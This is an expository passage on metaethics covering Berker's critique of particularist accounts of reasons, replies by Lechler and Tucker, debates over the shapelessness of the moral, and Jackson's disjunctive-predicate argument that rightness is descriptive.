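Now imagine a world where the pull between two particles can vanish or reverse depending on where other particles are, and where no formula describes how the pulls combine. It is hard to say what it would mean in this world for one particle to pull another to the left. It can't mean that the second particle would move left if nothing else acted on it, because the pull might be different if the other particles were gone. Nor can it mean that the second particle would tend to move right without this pull, because removing it might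 change the other pulls. And it can't mean that the pull contributes something leftward to the total, because the total need not be a sum.

Berker thinks that the word "reason" loses its meaning if particularists are right about reasons. He considers four accounts of what a reason is, and argues that holism rules out two of them and that non-combinatorialism prevents particularists from using the other two.

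### Isolation and removal

On the isolation account, a feature is a reason for an act if the act would be right in any situation where that feature was the only one that mattered morally. If Maya's loan is a reason to return Tom's book, then returning it would be right in any situation where only the loan mattered. This fact about hypothetical situations holds whether or not Tom stole the book, so the loan would still be a reason even if he did. The same reasoning applies to any feature, so the isolation account implies atomism.

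A holist can still find a use for considering features in isolation. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, distinguishes a feature's default weight, which it has in abstraction from any particular context, from its embedded weight, which it has in a given context. A promise has default weight in favour of keeping it, but if someone extracted the promise by threats, its embedded weight may be zero. Isolation may be a reasonable test of default weight, but what a person should do depends on embedded weights, which isolation does not reveal.

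On the removal account, a feature is a reason for an act if the act would be less right without it, provided everything else relevant stayed the same. Dancy objects with the example of doing something for a friend. The friendship is a reason to do it, but if the person were not a friend, doing the same thing for them might be even better.

Suppose the reasons for helping a friend have a total weight of 5, with 2 from the friendship and 3 from the person's need. Without the friendship, the need might count for 6, because helping someone you have no tie to is more generous. The total would then rise from 5 to 6, although a reason for helping had disappeared. Berker admits that Dancy's reading of the example is controversial. But holists must allow that some cases could have this structure, since they think that removing one feature can change what the others contribute. So they can't define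 a reason by how the total would change without it.

### Right-making reasons

On the right-making account, a reason for an act is a feature that helps make it right, and a reason against it is a feature that helps make it wrong. This is compatible with holism, because the same feature might help make one act right and another wrong. Berker argues, however, that the account makes sense only if reasons combine in a suitable way.

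Suppose only two features ever provide reasons. Let r1 and r2 be the weights of the reasons they provide concerning a particular act, with positive numbers for reasons in favour and negative numbers for reasons against. Berker considers four formulas for combining these weights into a total for the act. The table shows what happens when r2 = 2 and we add a reason of weight 3 against the act, so that r1 = −3.

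| Formula for the total | Total when r1 = 0 | Total when r1 = −3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 + r2 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| r1³ + r2 | 2 | −25 | −27 |
| r1² + r2 | 2 | 11 | +9 |
| r1 × r2 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Under the first formula, the reason against the act lowers the total by its own weight. Cubing r1 exaggerates this effect but keeps its direction. Squaring r1 reverses the direction, so the reason against the act raises the total from 2 to 11. It is hard to see why we should still call this a reason against the act.

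When we multiply the two numbers, the effect of each reason depends on whether the other counts for or against the act. If r2 = 2, a reason against the act with a value of −3 lowers the total from 0 to −6. But if r2 = −2, the same reason raises the total from 0 to 6, so two reasons against the act produce a total in its favour.

Berker calls a combinatorial function quasi-additive if every reason makes a discernible contribution of its own, every reason for an act raises the act's total, and every reason against it lowers the total. All additive functions are quasi-additive, and so is the one that uses the cube. If the total t is a smooth function of the reasons r1, …, rn, Berker's condition is that

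∂t/∂ri ≥ 0 for every i and for all values of the reasons.

Under this condition, increasing any number ri while holding the others fixed never lowers the total. The formula with the square fails because its derivative with respect to r1 is 2r1, which is negative whenever r1 is negative. The product fails because its derivative with respect to r1 is r2, which can also be negative.

Most possible combinatorial functions are not quasi-additive. A particularist who accepts the right-making account must therefore believe that the true function belongs to a small minority. But if non-combinatorialism is true, nobody can write this function down, so Berker asks how anyone could know that it is quasi-additive.

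Berker doubts the obvious answer, that the restriction follows from the meaning of "reason for", partly because quasi-additivity is so hard to define precisely. He also asks why, if the meanings of words impose this restriction, they do not impose enough others to yield a finite formula after all. He compares the particularist to someone who says that no finite formula captures an endless, non-repeating decimal, but that we can know that a 1 never comes directly after a 0.

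The comparison is less damaging than it looks. We could know this about a decimal if someone had generated its digits at random and skipped every 1 that would have followed a 0. A particularist can say that we know about quasi-additivity in a similar way, because we would not call something a reason for an act if it made the case for the act worse. The meaning of "reason" may impose further restrictions, but nothing guarantees that there are enough to yield a formula.

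### Whether favouring can be primitive

On the favouring account, a reason counts in favour of an act, not in favour of the claim that the act is right. Dancy thinks these are different relations. People sometimes think, "There is this reason for jumping, so I'll jump", without considering whether they ought to jump.

Berker replies that the two relations coincide within the three-level picture, because a feature makes an act right to some extent exactly when it provides a reason for that act. Even if the relations differ, he argues, reasoning that ends in an act can still be good or bad, and the weights and valences of the reasons determine which act is the correct conclusion. So there is a second combinatorial function, from the reasons to that act. Particularists would presumably say that this function has no finite expression either, and they would again have to explain how they know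 that it is quasi-additive.

Many philosophers think that nobody can define what it is to be a reason. T. M. Scanlon, for example, says that attempts to explain it always lead back to the idea of counting in favour. Berker can accept this and still ask particularists for an account of reasons, because he is not asking for a definition in more basic terms. He argues that even if counting in favour is a primitive relation, a thing that counts in favour of an act has to help the case for it. Otherwise, we do not understand what "in favour" means. So particularists cannot avoid the need for a quasi-additive function by calling the relation primitive.

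This answer works against anyone who says both that favouring is indefinable and that it places no restriction on how reasons combine. It doesn't show that a particularist who accepts the restriction has an incoherent notion of a reason.

### Lechler's defence of particularism

Lechler replies to Berker on behalf of particularists, beginning with an objection that Berker himself discusses. Perhaps reasons combine by different quasi-additive rules in different situations, and there is no finite way of saying which rule applies where. Then the function as a whole might be quasi-additive without having a finite expression.

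Berker answers that combining two quasi-additive rules can produce a rule that is not quasi-additive. In his example, one rule adds r1 and r2, and the other adds them and then subtracts 500. Each rule is quasi-additive on its own. The combined rule uses the second when r1 is exactly 10 and the first otherwise. If r2 is 0, the total is 9 when r1 is 9, −490 when r1 is 10, and 11 when r1 is 11. Under the combined rule, a reason for the act with a weight of 10 therefore greatly weakens the case for it.

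Lechler points out that not every combination of rules has this problem. Suppose that in some situations we add up the weights of the reasons, and in others we first double the weights of the reasons against an act. Under both rules, reasons against an act count against it. A particularist could know this, she says, without knowing which rule applies in which situation.

Whether Lechler's example succeeds depends on how we measure what a reason contributes. Suppose there is one reason against an act, with a weight of 10, and the doubling rule applies, so the total is −20. Now add another reason against the act, with a weight of 3, and suppose this changes the situation so that simple addition applies. The total rises to −13, even though within each situation every reason against the act counts against it. Lechler thinks that what happens within a situation is what matters. Berker's condition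 on derivatives compares totals as the reasons change, and by that standard her example can fail.

But some functions with no finite expression are quasi-additive even by the stricter standard. Suppose that weights are whole numbers, and that a reason with a weight of n contributes c(n) to the total, positively if it is for the act and negatively if it is against. Let c(0) = 0, and for each n let a coin toss decide whether c(n) is 1 or 2 greater than c(n − 1). Heavier reasons then always contribute more than lighter ones, and always in the right direction. But if the coin tosses follow no pattern, no finite formula gives c(n) for every n. Nobody thinks that reasons work like this, but the example shows that non-combinatorialism and quasi-additivity are consistent.

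Lechler answers Berker's remaining question, about knowledge, by saying that particularists don't need to know that the function is quasi-additive to talk coherently about reasons. This seems right, since people can talk sensibly about the shortest route to work without having proved that one route is shorter than all the others. If two routes turned out to be equally short, these people would have made a false assumption, but what they said would still have made sense.

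Lechler adds that particularists have evidence for quasi-additivity if reasons have combined quasi-additively in every situation they have considered. This is less convincing, because particularists think that patterns in familiar cases regularly break down in new ones, so they have little basis for assuming that this one will continue.

A further difficulty is that Dancy explicitly says reasons can fail to behave in this way. He compares them to rats, which may turn on each other even when they are supposed to be on the same side. His example is a joke about a restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Each fact is supposed to be a reason not to go, but terrible food in small portions is less bad than terrible food in large ones. Lechler finds the example unconvincing, because if the food is terrible, small portions are not a reason to stay away.

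She offers a better example. Bar A has live music, which is a reason to go there instead of bar B. You then learn that the musicians are bad, which is a reason not to go. Finally, you learn that they play folk music, which you don't much like. This is another reason not to go, but it also makes the bad playing easier to bear, because you are no expert on folk music. So you are less reluctant to go than you were before you learned it.

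Suppose the live music has a weight of 3 in favour of going and the bad playing has a weight of 6 against, for a total of −3. When you learn that it is folk music, the weight of the bad playing drops to 3 and the folk music adds a weight of 1 against going, so the total becomes 3 − 3 − 1 = −1. Lechler says that the folk music makes a direct contribution of −1, which agrees with its valence, and an indirect contribution of +3, because it attenuates another reason. On her reading, Dancy denies only that the sum of the two contributions must agree with the reason's valence, so he can accept that the direct contribution must agree with it.

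Lechler thinks the disagreement is really about what weighing reasons involves. Berker seems to think we first work out all the reasons and their weights, then combine them. Dancy thinks we take in one consideration at a time, and each new one may change the weights of the earlier ones.

This defence creates a problem for particularists. In the example of the bar, once we know the final weights, we only have to add them up. The only irregularity is in how the context sets the weights. So if Dancy's examples all work like this one, they support holism but not non-combinatorialism.

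### Holism with ordinary addition

Tucker uses the same idea to defend a version of holism on which reasons always combine by addition. Suppose that a benefit to Bert alone or Ernie alone has a weight of 10, but benefits to both have a total weight of 18 rather than 20. Tucker argues that the weights still add up because each benefit makes the other slightly less weighty. When an act benefits both, each benefit has a weight of 9, for a total of 18.

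Some apparent failures of addition do not need this treatment. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, but together they are a weaker reason, because the rain cools you down. Tucker, like several other philosophers, answers that heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable. If we count the misery itself, there is no failure of addition left to explain. Other examples count something twice. Shooting someone would cause pain, and it would cause severe pain. Both facts are reasons not to do it, but we should not add their weights, just as we would not add the weight of a phone's processor to the weight of the phone.

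Tucker holds that something must explain every departure from a reason's default weight, so we can't defend the claim that reasons add up just by adjusting the weights until the sum comes out right. In the case of Bert and Ernie, the explanation is that an additional benefit matters less when someone else is benefiting too. If we had to invent a new explanation for every case, it would be much less clear that the reasons were adding up.

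Tucker argues that a reason's weight, like physical weight, can depend on only a limited number of conditions, so his holist is not a particularist. You weigh slightly less when the Moon is overhead, but once we fix a few facts of this kind, your weight stays the same whatever else changes. Joshua Gert similarly argues that particularism conflicts with common-sense features of reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gert seems to think these features support atomism, whereas Cullity and Tucker think they are compatible with moderate holism. A particularist could reply that a reason's weight need not resemble physical weight in this respect.

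Berker's argument does not affect moderate holists. They agree that neither isolation nor removal explains what a reason is, but they can accept the right-making account. If they can write down the function by which reasons combine, they can check whether it is quasi-additive.

Berker doubts that committed particularists would give up non-combinatorialism. If they did, they would have to join debates they regard as misguided, such as whether the right act is the one with the highest total or any act with a high enough total, and whether "high enough" means the same in every situation. Giving it up may be unattractive to them, but it would not make their position incoherent.

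Non-combinatorialism also makes little difference to the argument against normative properties. Suppose we know that the right act is the one with the highest total, but there is no finite way of saying which descriptive features provide reasons or how much those reasons weigh. We still could not say what right acts have in common descriptively. So the argument's second step, that right acts share no descriptive pattern if reasons are holistic, does not depend on non-combinatorialism.

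Berker thinks particularists would do better to abandon the three-level picture. They could say that the whole situation determines which acts are right, without individual reasons in between, and that no finite formula describes how. He finds it odd that particularists are certain morality has exactly three levels when they think we can never fully work out how one level depends on another. But particularists who took his advice would lose their main argument, which starts from how reasons behave, and Berker suspects that if what they really believe is true, nobody could ever establish it.

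His suggestion also shows why the argument doesn't threaten normative properties in general. Someone who gives up the idea that reasons determine rightness can still think that acts are right or wrong. Even a particularist who keeps holism and non-combinatorialism would have to conclude at most that she can't explain what she means by "reason". It would take a further argument to show that nothing is a reason, and another to show that nothing is right. If she drops reasons from her theory, she can still claim that right acts share no descriptive pattern, but she will have to defend that claim by looking at the acts themselves.

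## Whether right acts share a descriptive pattern

Someone who finds counterexamples to the utilitarian account of what right acts have in common, and to every other account of the same kind, may suspect that right acts have nothing in common except being right. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness, a label from Simon Blackburn. It is the claim that the things a normative predicate applies to share no unifying descriptive similarity. Step 2 of the combined argument infers shapelessness from holism, and step 3 infers from shapelessness that rightness is not a descriptive property.

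### Formulas, similarities and properties

Someone who says that right acts share no descriptive pattern may mean any of three things:

- No formula: no finite descriptive predicate is true of all and only the right acts, actual and possible.
- No similarity: right acts do not resemble one another in any descriptive way that sets them apart from other acts.
- No property: rightness is not identical to any descriptive property.

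Shapelessness is the claim that right acts share no descriptive pattern, and it does not follow from the claim that no descriptive formula picks them out. Any language has only countably many finite expressions, but uncountably many lengths exist, so some length r has no finite description. All rods shorter than r are alike in an obvious way, even though no formula picks out exactly those rods. Similarly, Vayrynen points out that right acts would not be shapeless if their descriptive pattern were merely too complex for us to put into words.

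Things can fit a formula even if they are not similar. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of jade. The word "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. They may have little in common, but "is jadeite or nephrite" is a short formula that covers every piece of jade and nothing else.

Moore allowed that all and only good things might share some descriptive feature, although he denied that goodness was that feature. So someone can think that goodness is irreducible without thinking that good things are shapeless. Step 3 raises the question of whether shapelessness implies irreducibility.

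Vayrynen takes shapelessness to be the claim that even with a completed moral theory, we would find no descriptive similarity among right acts. A reductive realist could accept the weaker claim that the meaning of "right" includes no descriptive pattern. Such a realist may hold that rightness is the maximising of happiness, but that this is a discovery, like the fact that water is H2O, and that nobody could reach it by reflecting on the word "right".

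### McDowell, Dancy and Little

John McDowell introduced the idea in 1981 in an argument against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie. Roberts (2011) writes in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that McDowell took both to believe that values are not part of the world, and that a moral judgement has two components, detecting some descriptive feature and having an attitude towards it. If this were true, every moral word would have a matching descriptive feature, and an outsider who did not share the attitude could learn to apply the word by looking for the feature. McDowell doubted that an outsider could do this. One explanation of the outsider's failure is that no such feature exists.

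McDowell added that supervenience does not guarantee that it exists, since supervenience allows acts that are morally alike to have nothing descriptive in common.

The outsider's failure is weak evidence for shapelessness, because it has another explanation. Roberts describes a view on which acts are tactful because of a set of descriptive features, all to do with other people's feelings, that someone who doesn't care about tact would find too hard to pick out. On this view, the outsider would fail even though tactful acts share a descriptive pattern. McDowell claimed only that shapelessness is possible, and Roberts thinks there is no knockdown argument either way. The strongest conclusion Vayrynen found anyone explicitly defending is that, for all we know, the moral is shapeless, and he replies that, for all he knows, it is not.

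In 1993, Dancy tentatively suggested that an act's wrongness is not something additional to the features that make it wrong. A cliff is dangerous in virtue of other properties, such as its steepness and crumbling surface, and an act is similarly wrong in virtue of its other features. On this view, those features are the act's wrongness, though quite different features may be the wrongness of another act.

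Margaret Little suggested that tropes might help make sense of this. A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as the redness of one apple. In classic trope theory, a property is a bundle of tropes that resemble one another exactly. McNaughton and Rawling object that there would then be no property of wrongness. Suppose that the wrongness of one act is its deceiving someone and the wrongness of another is its causing pain. These two tropes don't resemble each other, so they can't belong to the same property. This argument leads to a sceptical conclusion like that of step 5 without using step 4, but McNaughton and Rawling don't accept that conclusion. They infer instead that an act's wrongness is distinct from the features that make it wrong.

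Dancy and Little have both used shapelessness to argue against reducing moral properties to natural ones. But Vayrynen finds it unclear whether Little means that moral words, concepts or properties lack a shape. The difference matters because two concepts with nothing in common may still pick out one property. Dancy later became more cautious. Tsu reports that in 2004 Dancy argued that particularism is not merely the claim that the moral is shapeless with respect to the natural, because a particularist can allow that moral properties are themselves natural. On this account, Dancy's particularism does not depend on step 3.

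### Whether holism leads to shapelessness

Holism seems to support shapelessness. If pleasure, promises and loans each count for some acts and not for others, none of them will be what right acts have in common. We could add conditions, such as that the pleasure is not malicious, but a holist expects the new features' relevance to vary with context too. After enough failures, it may seem that right acts share no descriptive pattern.

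This reasoning assumes that the variation follows no rule. But a feature can change its valence while one short descriptive principle covers every case, as in the earlier example of falsehood in a game of bluff. The acts that satisfy such a principle share a descriptive pattern, so holism does not imply shapelessness, and step 2 is false as it stands.

Tsu starts from a stronger premise, that no true principles connect descriptive features with moral ones. He argues that if all right acts shared some descriptive property, a principle could connect that property with rightness. If there are no such principles, it follows that right acts share no descriptive property. This argument works for any similarity that a principle could state. But right acts might resemble one another in a way that no finite principle could express, like the rods shorter than r. Particularists who deny only that finite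 principles capture morality therefore cannot conclude that right acts are shapeless.

Roberts argues in the opposite direction, from shapelessness to holism. She discusses "thick" concepts such as tact and courage, which are evaluative but more specific than "good" and "right". Some philosophers believe that we can't analyse these concepts into a description plus a general evaluation such as "good". Roberts argues that these philosophers must accept that thick concepts are shapeless, and that this commits them to a radical holism. Leaving a conversation quietly can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to yourself. Interrupting someone may be impolite but tactful if it saves her from a blunder. On the view Roberts describes, what makes one act tactful may make another tactless, and there is no useful general principle for telling when.

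If she is right, shapelessness implies holism, but step 2 needs holism to imply shapelessness. It is also doubtful that shapelessness implies holism. Being jadeite makes a stone jade in every context, however little jadeite has in common with nephrite. Similarly, if infinitely many descriptive features each counted in favour of acts in every context, and these features had nothing in common, right acts might be shapeless even though no reason ever changed its valence. To get from shapelessness to holism, one must add that the features which make an act tactful or right in one case could recur in another without doing so.

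Shapelessness is compatible with supervenience as a claim about whole possible worlds, but Roberts thinks it conflicts with a local version, on which any two acts with the same descriptive features have the same moral features. She thinks the local version avoids this conflict only if an act's features include everything about the world around it. Two interruptions might match in their words and tone, while something in the surroundings makes only one of them tactful. This example shows that some of the surroundings matter, but a further argument is needed to show that a difference in a distant galaxy could matter too.

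A defender of step 2 can repair it by adding the premise that reasons are holistic and that no descriptive similarity underlies the way they vary with context and combine. Shapelessness then more or less follows. But this premise is nearly as strong as shapelessness, and the examples of stolen books and malicious pleasure do not establish it.

### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that right acts must have something descriptive in common, because otherwise we could not have learned the word "right". They begin with an ability that people have with many words. After seeing enough examples of games, we can say of something new whether it is a game, or that it is a borderline case. With the details that Tsu supplies, and one premise that he leaves implicit, the argument runs as follows:

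1. People who have learned "right" from a finite number of cases can apply it correctly to new ones.
2. They cannot do this by remembering all the cases to which the word applies, because they have encountered only a few of them.
3. The best explanation is that they have latched on to something that right acts have in common.
4. What they have latched on to is descriptive, since descriptive information is what they go on when they judge an act.
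5. So right acts share a descriptive pattern.

Premise 4 is the implicit one. Without it, the argument shows only that right acts have something in common, and everyone agrees that they have rightness in common.

The pattern need not be simple. Wittgenstein claimed that games share no common feature and are united only by overlapping similarities, like the members of a family. Suppose that games G1 and G2 share feature F1, that G2 and G3 share F2, and that G3 and G4 share F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four games still share the feature of having F1 or F2 or F3, which they call a disjunctive commonality. Tsu defends this commonality against the charge that it is trivial. The claim that three features are enough to cover every game is substantive, unlike the claim that any four things share the feature of being one of those four.

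However, a pattern has to cover all games and only games, and overlapping similarities make this difficult. If F1 is having a winner and F2 is using a ball, then elections have F1 and some physiotherapy exercises have F2. We would have to add clauses to exclude these cases, and the overlapping similarities among games do not guarantee that the list of clauses is finite.

Some critics doubt premise 1. Citing experiments on moral judgement, they suggest that we have no clear moral concepts, only a jumble of dispositions to judge cases inconsistently. Tsu thinks defenders of shapelessness do better to accept that we are competent with moral words and look for another explanation of that competence, and he considers several.

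Jay Garfield objects that a pattern must be short and clear for us to learn it. If the pattern shared by games or by right acts were short and clear, somebody would presumably have stated it by now. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people often learn patterns they can't put into words, as children do with grammar. Tsu accepts that a pattern might exist even if we can't state it, but he thinks Jackson, Pettit and Smith still need to explain how we grasp something so complex.

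Dancy appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify typical members of a category faster than untypical ones. They take less time to recognise that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. This suggests that we learn the word "bird" from features of typical birds, without detecting anything that all birds share. Similarly, the logician John Horty thinks that we learn generalisations that allow for exceptions. We infer that Tweety flies when we hear that Tweety is a bird, and take it back when we hear that Tweety is a penguin.

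These theories weaken premise 3, since they explain how people could learn a word without identifying a feature shared by everything it applies to. But they don't show that no such feature exists. All birds, including penguins, descend from a common ancestor, although children learn the word "bird" without knowing this. Horty's theory also leaves part of the original question open. A competent speaker has to recognise new exceptions as well as new typical cases, and if she does this reliably, her success with the exceptions needs an explanation too.

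Lawton (2015), in *Rational Argument in Moral Philosophy*, thinks that both sides take for granted a picture of how learning a concept must work. He offers family resemblance as another way of seeing how concepts are related, not as a rival theory of learning. His diagnosis may explain why premise 3 looks compelling to people who have never considered an alternative, but it does not establish whether right acts share a pattern.

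Jackson, Pettit and Smith could strengthen their argument by starting from the brain. A person sorts new acts into right and wrong using a finite mechanism that responds to descriptive information. All the acts she would call right therefore have something descriptive in common, since each would cause this mechanism to produce the same output. The same would be true of any finite learner, human or machine.

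But the acts she would call right may not be the right acts. She makes mistakes, and some possible acts are too complicated for her to consider. We can exclude the mistakes by restricting the claim to what she would say if she judged well, but "well" is a normative word. Even if she never made a mistake, this argument would show only that the acts have a common effect on her, not that they resemble one another in any other way.

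McDowell's own account of competence allows for this. On his view, people who use a moral word correctly share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes their interests, their sense of humour and their sense of what is outrageous. Tsu illustrates this with the Chinese concept of filial piety, which covers a grown man dancing in a colourful costume for his aged parents. A foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they count as filial piety or what else would.

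A defender of shapelessness can use this to reject premise 4. In her view, people recognize something that right acts share, but they can see it only from within a moral outlook, and only moral words describe it. Roberts makes a similar point about tact, which on this view has an evaluative shape but no descriptive one. Tsu notes that McDowell can accept that there is a descriptive pattern as well, as long as he denies that our competence requires one.

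This reply defeats the learning argument but does little to explain how we recognise right acts. Saying that they share the property of being right does not help much, and the appeal to a shared form of life explains only who can recognise them.

### Predicates and how things are

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also have an argument that does not depend on how we learn words. They regard it as a platitude that predicates apply because of how things are, and they think moral predicates apply because of how things are descriptively. This is why people challenge defenders of abortion to explain why they oppose infanticide, and ask those who object to contraception as unnatural why they don't object to spectacles. If right acts had nothing descriptive in common, they argue, it would be incredible that we managed to apply the word "right" to all of them and to nothing else.

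Tsu divides the platitude into two claims. The first is that the same predicate applies to two descriptively similar things unless there is a good reason why it does not. The second is that the same predicate does not apply to two descriptively dissimilar things unless there is a good reason why it does. Shapelessness conflicts only with the second claim.

The examples about abortion and spectacles, however, support only the claim about similar things. In each, someone has to explain why she judges two similar acts differently. Nobody thinks it strange that returning a book and rescuing a child are both right, or demands a special justification for calling both "right". When people ask for a relevant difference between two cases, they rely on something like supervenience, and supervenience is compatible with shapelessness.

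Tsu also gives examples of words that we apply consistently to dissimilar things, such as "jade" and the invented word "grue". "Grue" applies to things that look green if examined up to today and to things that look blue if examined later. Anyone could follow this rule, although the things it covers differ in colour. But both words have short definitions, which explain how people use them consistently. The examples therefore show that consistent use does not require a similarity, but they don't show that it is possible with neither a similarity nor a formula. A particularist needs this second claim if she thinks that we apply "right" consistently.

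Whether right acts share a descriptive pattern depends largely on what counts as similar. Jadeite and nephrite differ in their chemistry, but they may be quite similar in how they look or what people make from them. Tsu complains that Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not say which standard of similarity they mean, and that their platitude is empty without one. The complaint applies equally to defenders of shapelessness, who claim that right acts are dissimilar and so need a standard too. If any shared feature counted as a similarity, no collection of things would be shapeless.

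### Patterns in our responses

Colours and jokes suggest a position between the two sides. Perhaps funny jokes have nothing in common except that they amuse people like us. Similarly, the only descriptive pattern that right acts share might be in how we respond to them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call this view restricted particularism. They accept that their argument about how things are does not rule it out, because our responses are part of how things are.

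They object that this view makes nonsense of moral argument. When people disagree about abortion, they compare it with infanticide or contraception, and they treat similarities between these acts as important. If wrong acts had only our response to them in common, it is not obvious why these similarities should matter.

Lopez de Sa (2008), in *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, agrees that people who argue about values are committed to the relevance of descriptive similarities. He explains this commitment by a presupposition of their conversation, and he thinks this explanation suits theories such as David Lewis's, on which values depend on what we are disposed to value. One way to develop this idea is to say that people who argue about abortion assume they would respond alike if they knew the same facts. If one of them points out how abortion resembles infanticide,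 he gives the other a reason to expect to respond to both in the same way. The similarity is then relevant to their argument even if all wrong acts have nothing in common.

This seems a good answer to the objection, but it does not help the combined argument. Restricted particularists accept that there is a descriptive pattern that includes us as well as the acts. If people's responses are descriptive facts, rightness might be the descriptive property of producing a certain response in them, and a reductive realist could accept that. To avoid this result, one would have to say that only normative words can describe the relevant responses, for example as the responses an act merits. Vayrynen observes that a theory of this kind would imply shapelessness but is more controversial than shapelessness itself.

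### From shapelessness to irreducibility

According to Step 3, if right acts are shapeless, then rightness is not a descriptive property. Roberts sees that this does not follow automatically, since someone could construct for tact the kind of enormous "or" statement that Jackson constructs for rightness. Anyone who thinks tact is irreducible must therefore deny that such a long list gives us the property. One way is to defend a theory of properties that excludes lists of unrelated items, but Step 3 then depends on that theory as well as on shapelessness.

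Vayrynen doubts that shapelessness has any special significance for ethics, because he thinks it is common elsewhere. If we can't say what right acts have in common without using evaluative words, we also can't say what the members of many ordinary categories have in common without using the word for that category or its close relatives. He argues that factors that aren't specific to evaluation explain both shapelessness and the outsider's difficulty in learning evaluative words.

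Pain is one of his examples. Perhaps nothing physical unites all pains, because pain involves one kind of physical state in humans and a very different one in other animals. Many philosophers of mind accept this and still believe that each pain is a physical event. According to functionalists, pains belong together because of what they do, such as making an animal withdraw from whatever is injuring it. If the shapelessness of pain does not show that pains are something more than physical, it is not clear why the shapelessness of rightness should show anything comparable about right acts.

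Roberts has a partial answer. She says that "animal" may be shapeless at a more basic level of description, but that animals still have a non-evaluative shape because they share the property of being animals. She claims that only an evaluative description captures what tactful acts have in common. This difference is real, but it arises partly because she sets aside every evaluative word when describing tactful acts but keeps the word "animal" when describing animals. Without "animal", "organism", "species" and the rest of the vocabulary of biology, it may be just as hard to say what animals have in common.

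McNaughton and Rawling also think philosophers have expected too much from patterns, although they believe normative facts are irreducible. They distinguish two problems. The pattern problem is whether grouping certain facts as reasons makes sense from the descriptive point of view. The problem of normativity is whether the fact that something is a reason is itself a descriptive fact.

They compare reasons with tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but tin openers come in many forms, and physics cannot explain why they belong together because it does not deal with purposes. Similarly, every reason might be a descriptive fact even though nothing descriptive explains why those facts, and not others, are reasons. The pattern problem would then have no solution in descriptive terms, and whether being a reason is a descriptive property would still be an open question.

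Suppose the pattern problem has a simple solution: necessarily, people have reason to do something if and only if it would increase happiness. McNaughton and Rawling, following Derek Parfit, point out that this could be true in three ways. "She has reason to do it" and "it would increase happiness" might mean the same thing, they might be two ways of reporting one fact, or they might be used to report two different facts.

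Suppose that if Anne reads to Betty, both of them will enjoy it and nobody will be worse off. Anne then has a reason to read to Betty because reading would increase happiness. McNaughton and Rawling think that the fact that reading would increase happiness and the fact that Anne has a reason to read are two different facts. They argue that if one property holds because of another, the two are not the same property. A perfect correlation between reasons and happiness would therefore not show that being a reason is descriptive.

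Jackson, McNaughton and Rawling thus agree that the existence of a pattern does not settle whether normative properties are descriptive. If Jackson is right that rightness could be a descriptive property with no pattern, step 3 is false. If McNaughton and Rawling are right, and their argument extends from reasons to rightness, then rightness is not descriptive whether or not right acts share a pattern, so step 3 is true but steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary.

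A defender of the combined argument might therefore want to replace the first three steps with the argument about Anne and Betty, but she could not combine that argument with Jackson's case for step 4. The argument about Anne and Betty implies that two properties can be distinct even if, necessarily, whatever has one has the other, and Jackson's case requires this to be impossible.

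## The argument that every normative property is a descriptive one

Frank Jackson uses his enormous "or" statement to argue for step 4 of the combined argument, that any property of rightness is descriptive, without saying what right acts have in common. Wielenberg (2011), in *The Failure of Brown's New Supervenience Argument*, traces arguments of this type back at least to a 1978 paper by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Jackson applied one to ethics twenty years later. Streumer defended the argument in *Are There Irreducibly Normative Properties?* (2008), and *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) contains three versions of it.

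### Building the predicate D*

The construction is easiest to follow with only a few possibilities. Suppose that only five acts are possible, each in its own world, and that Maya has borrowed a book from Tom in all five. Suppose also that the table lists every descriptive difference between these worlds.

| World | What Maya does | Who owns the book | Is a child drowning nearby? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
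| 1 | takes the book to Tom | Tom | no | right |
| 2 | takes the book to the library | the library | no | right |
| 3 | pulls the child out of the pond | Tom | yes | right |
| 4 | takes the book to Tom | the library | no | wrong |
| 5 | takes the book to Tom | Tom | yes | wrong |

The predicate D* takes two steps to build and two more to check:

1. Describe each right act and its world completely, in descriptive words. This gives three predicates. D1 is "takes the book to Tom, in a world where Tom owns it and no child is drowning". D2 and D3 describe the right acts in worlds 2 and 3 in the same way.
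2. Join the three predicates with "or". D* is "is D1 or D2 or D3". It is a descriptive predicate, because "or" adds no normative vocabulary.
3. Check that every right act is D*. There are only three right acts, and each fits its own description.
4. Check that every act that is D* is right. An act that is D* fits at least one of the three descriptions. If it fits D1, it matches the right act in world 1 in every descriptive respect, and so does its world. By supervenience, it is right too. The same reasoning applies to D2 and D3.

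So in every possible world, an act is right if and only if it is D*.

The argument relies on supervenience only at the fourth step, to rule out a sixth world that is descriptively exactly like world 1 but in which taking the book to Tom was wrong. If there were such a world, D1 would be true of that wrong act, and "is D*" would no longer imply "is right".

The final step uses principle (N), according to which two predicates ascribe the same property if and only if they are necessarily coextensive. "Is right" and "is D*" are necessarily coextensive, so if "is right" ascribes a property, "is D*" ascribes it too. Streumer defines a descriptive property as one that a descriptive predicate can ascribe. So if there is a property of rightness, it is descriptive.

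Jackson was less confident about the last step than Streumer is. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, quotes Jackson as saying that necessary coextension gives a "strong but not apodictic" reason, one short of proof, for identifying ethical and natural properties. Streumer thinks (N) follows from what properties are, namely ways objects can be. Many realists reject either (N) or his definition of a descriptive property.

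Possible worlds are larger and more numerous than the five in the table. A complete description of the actual world would include every object, all its descriptive properties, and the fact that nothing else exists. It would also have to single out the act in question, since most worlds contain both right and wrong acts. D* would be infinitely long, because infinitely many right acts are possible.

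Glanzberg (2018), in *Supervenience and Infinitary Logic*, observes that some philosophers have been troubled that such predicates are infinite, but that logicians, who have studied infinite "and" and "or" in depth, tend to react differently. Another problem is that no language has a word for every object and property. According to Schroeder (2018), in *Willing Belief*, Streumer allows objects and properties without names to serve as their own names. Schroeder thinks this makes it far too easy for a property to count as descriptive.

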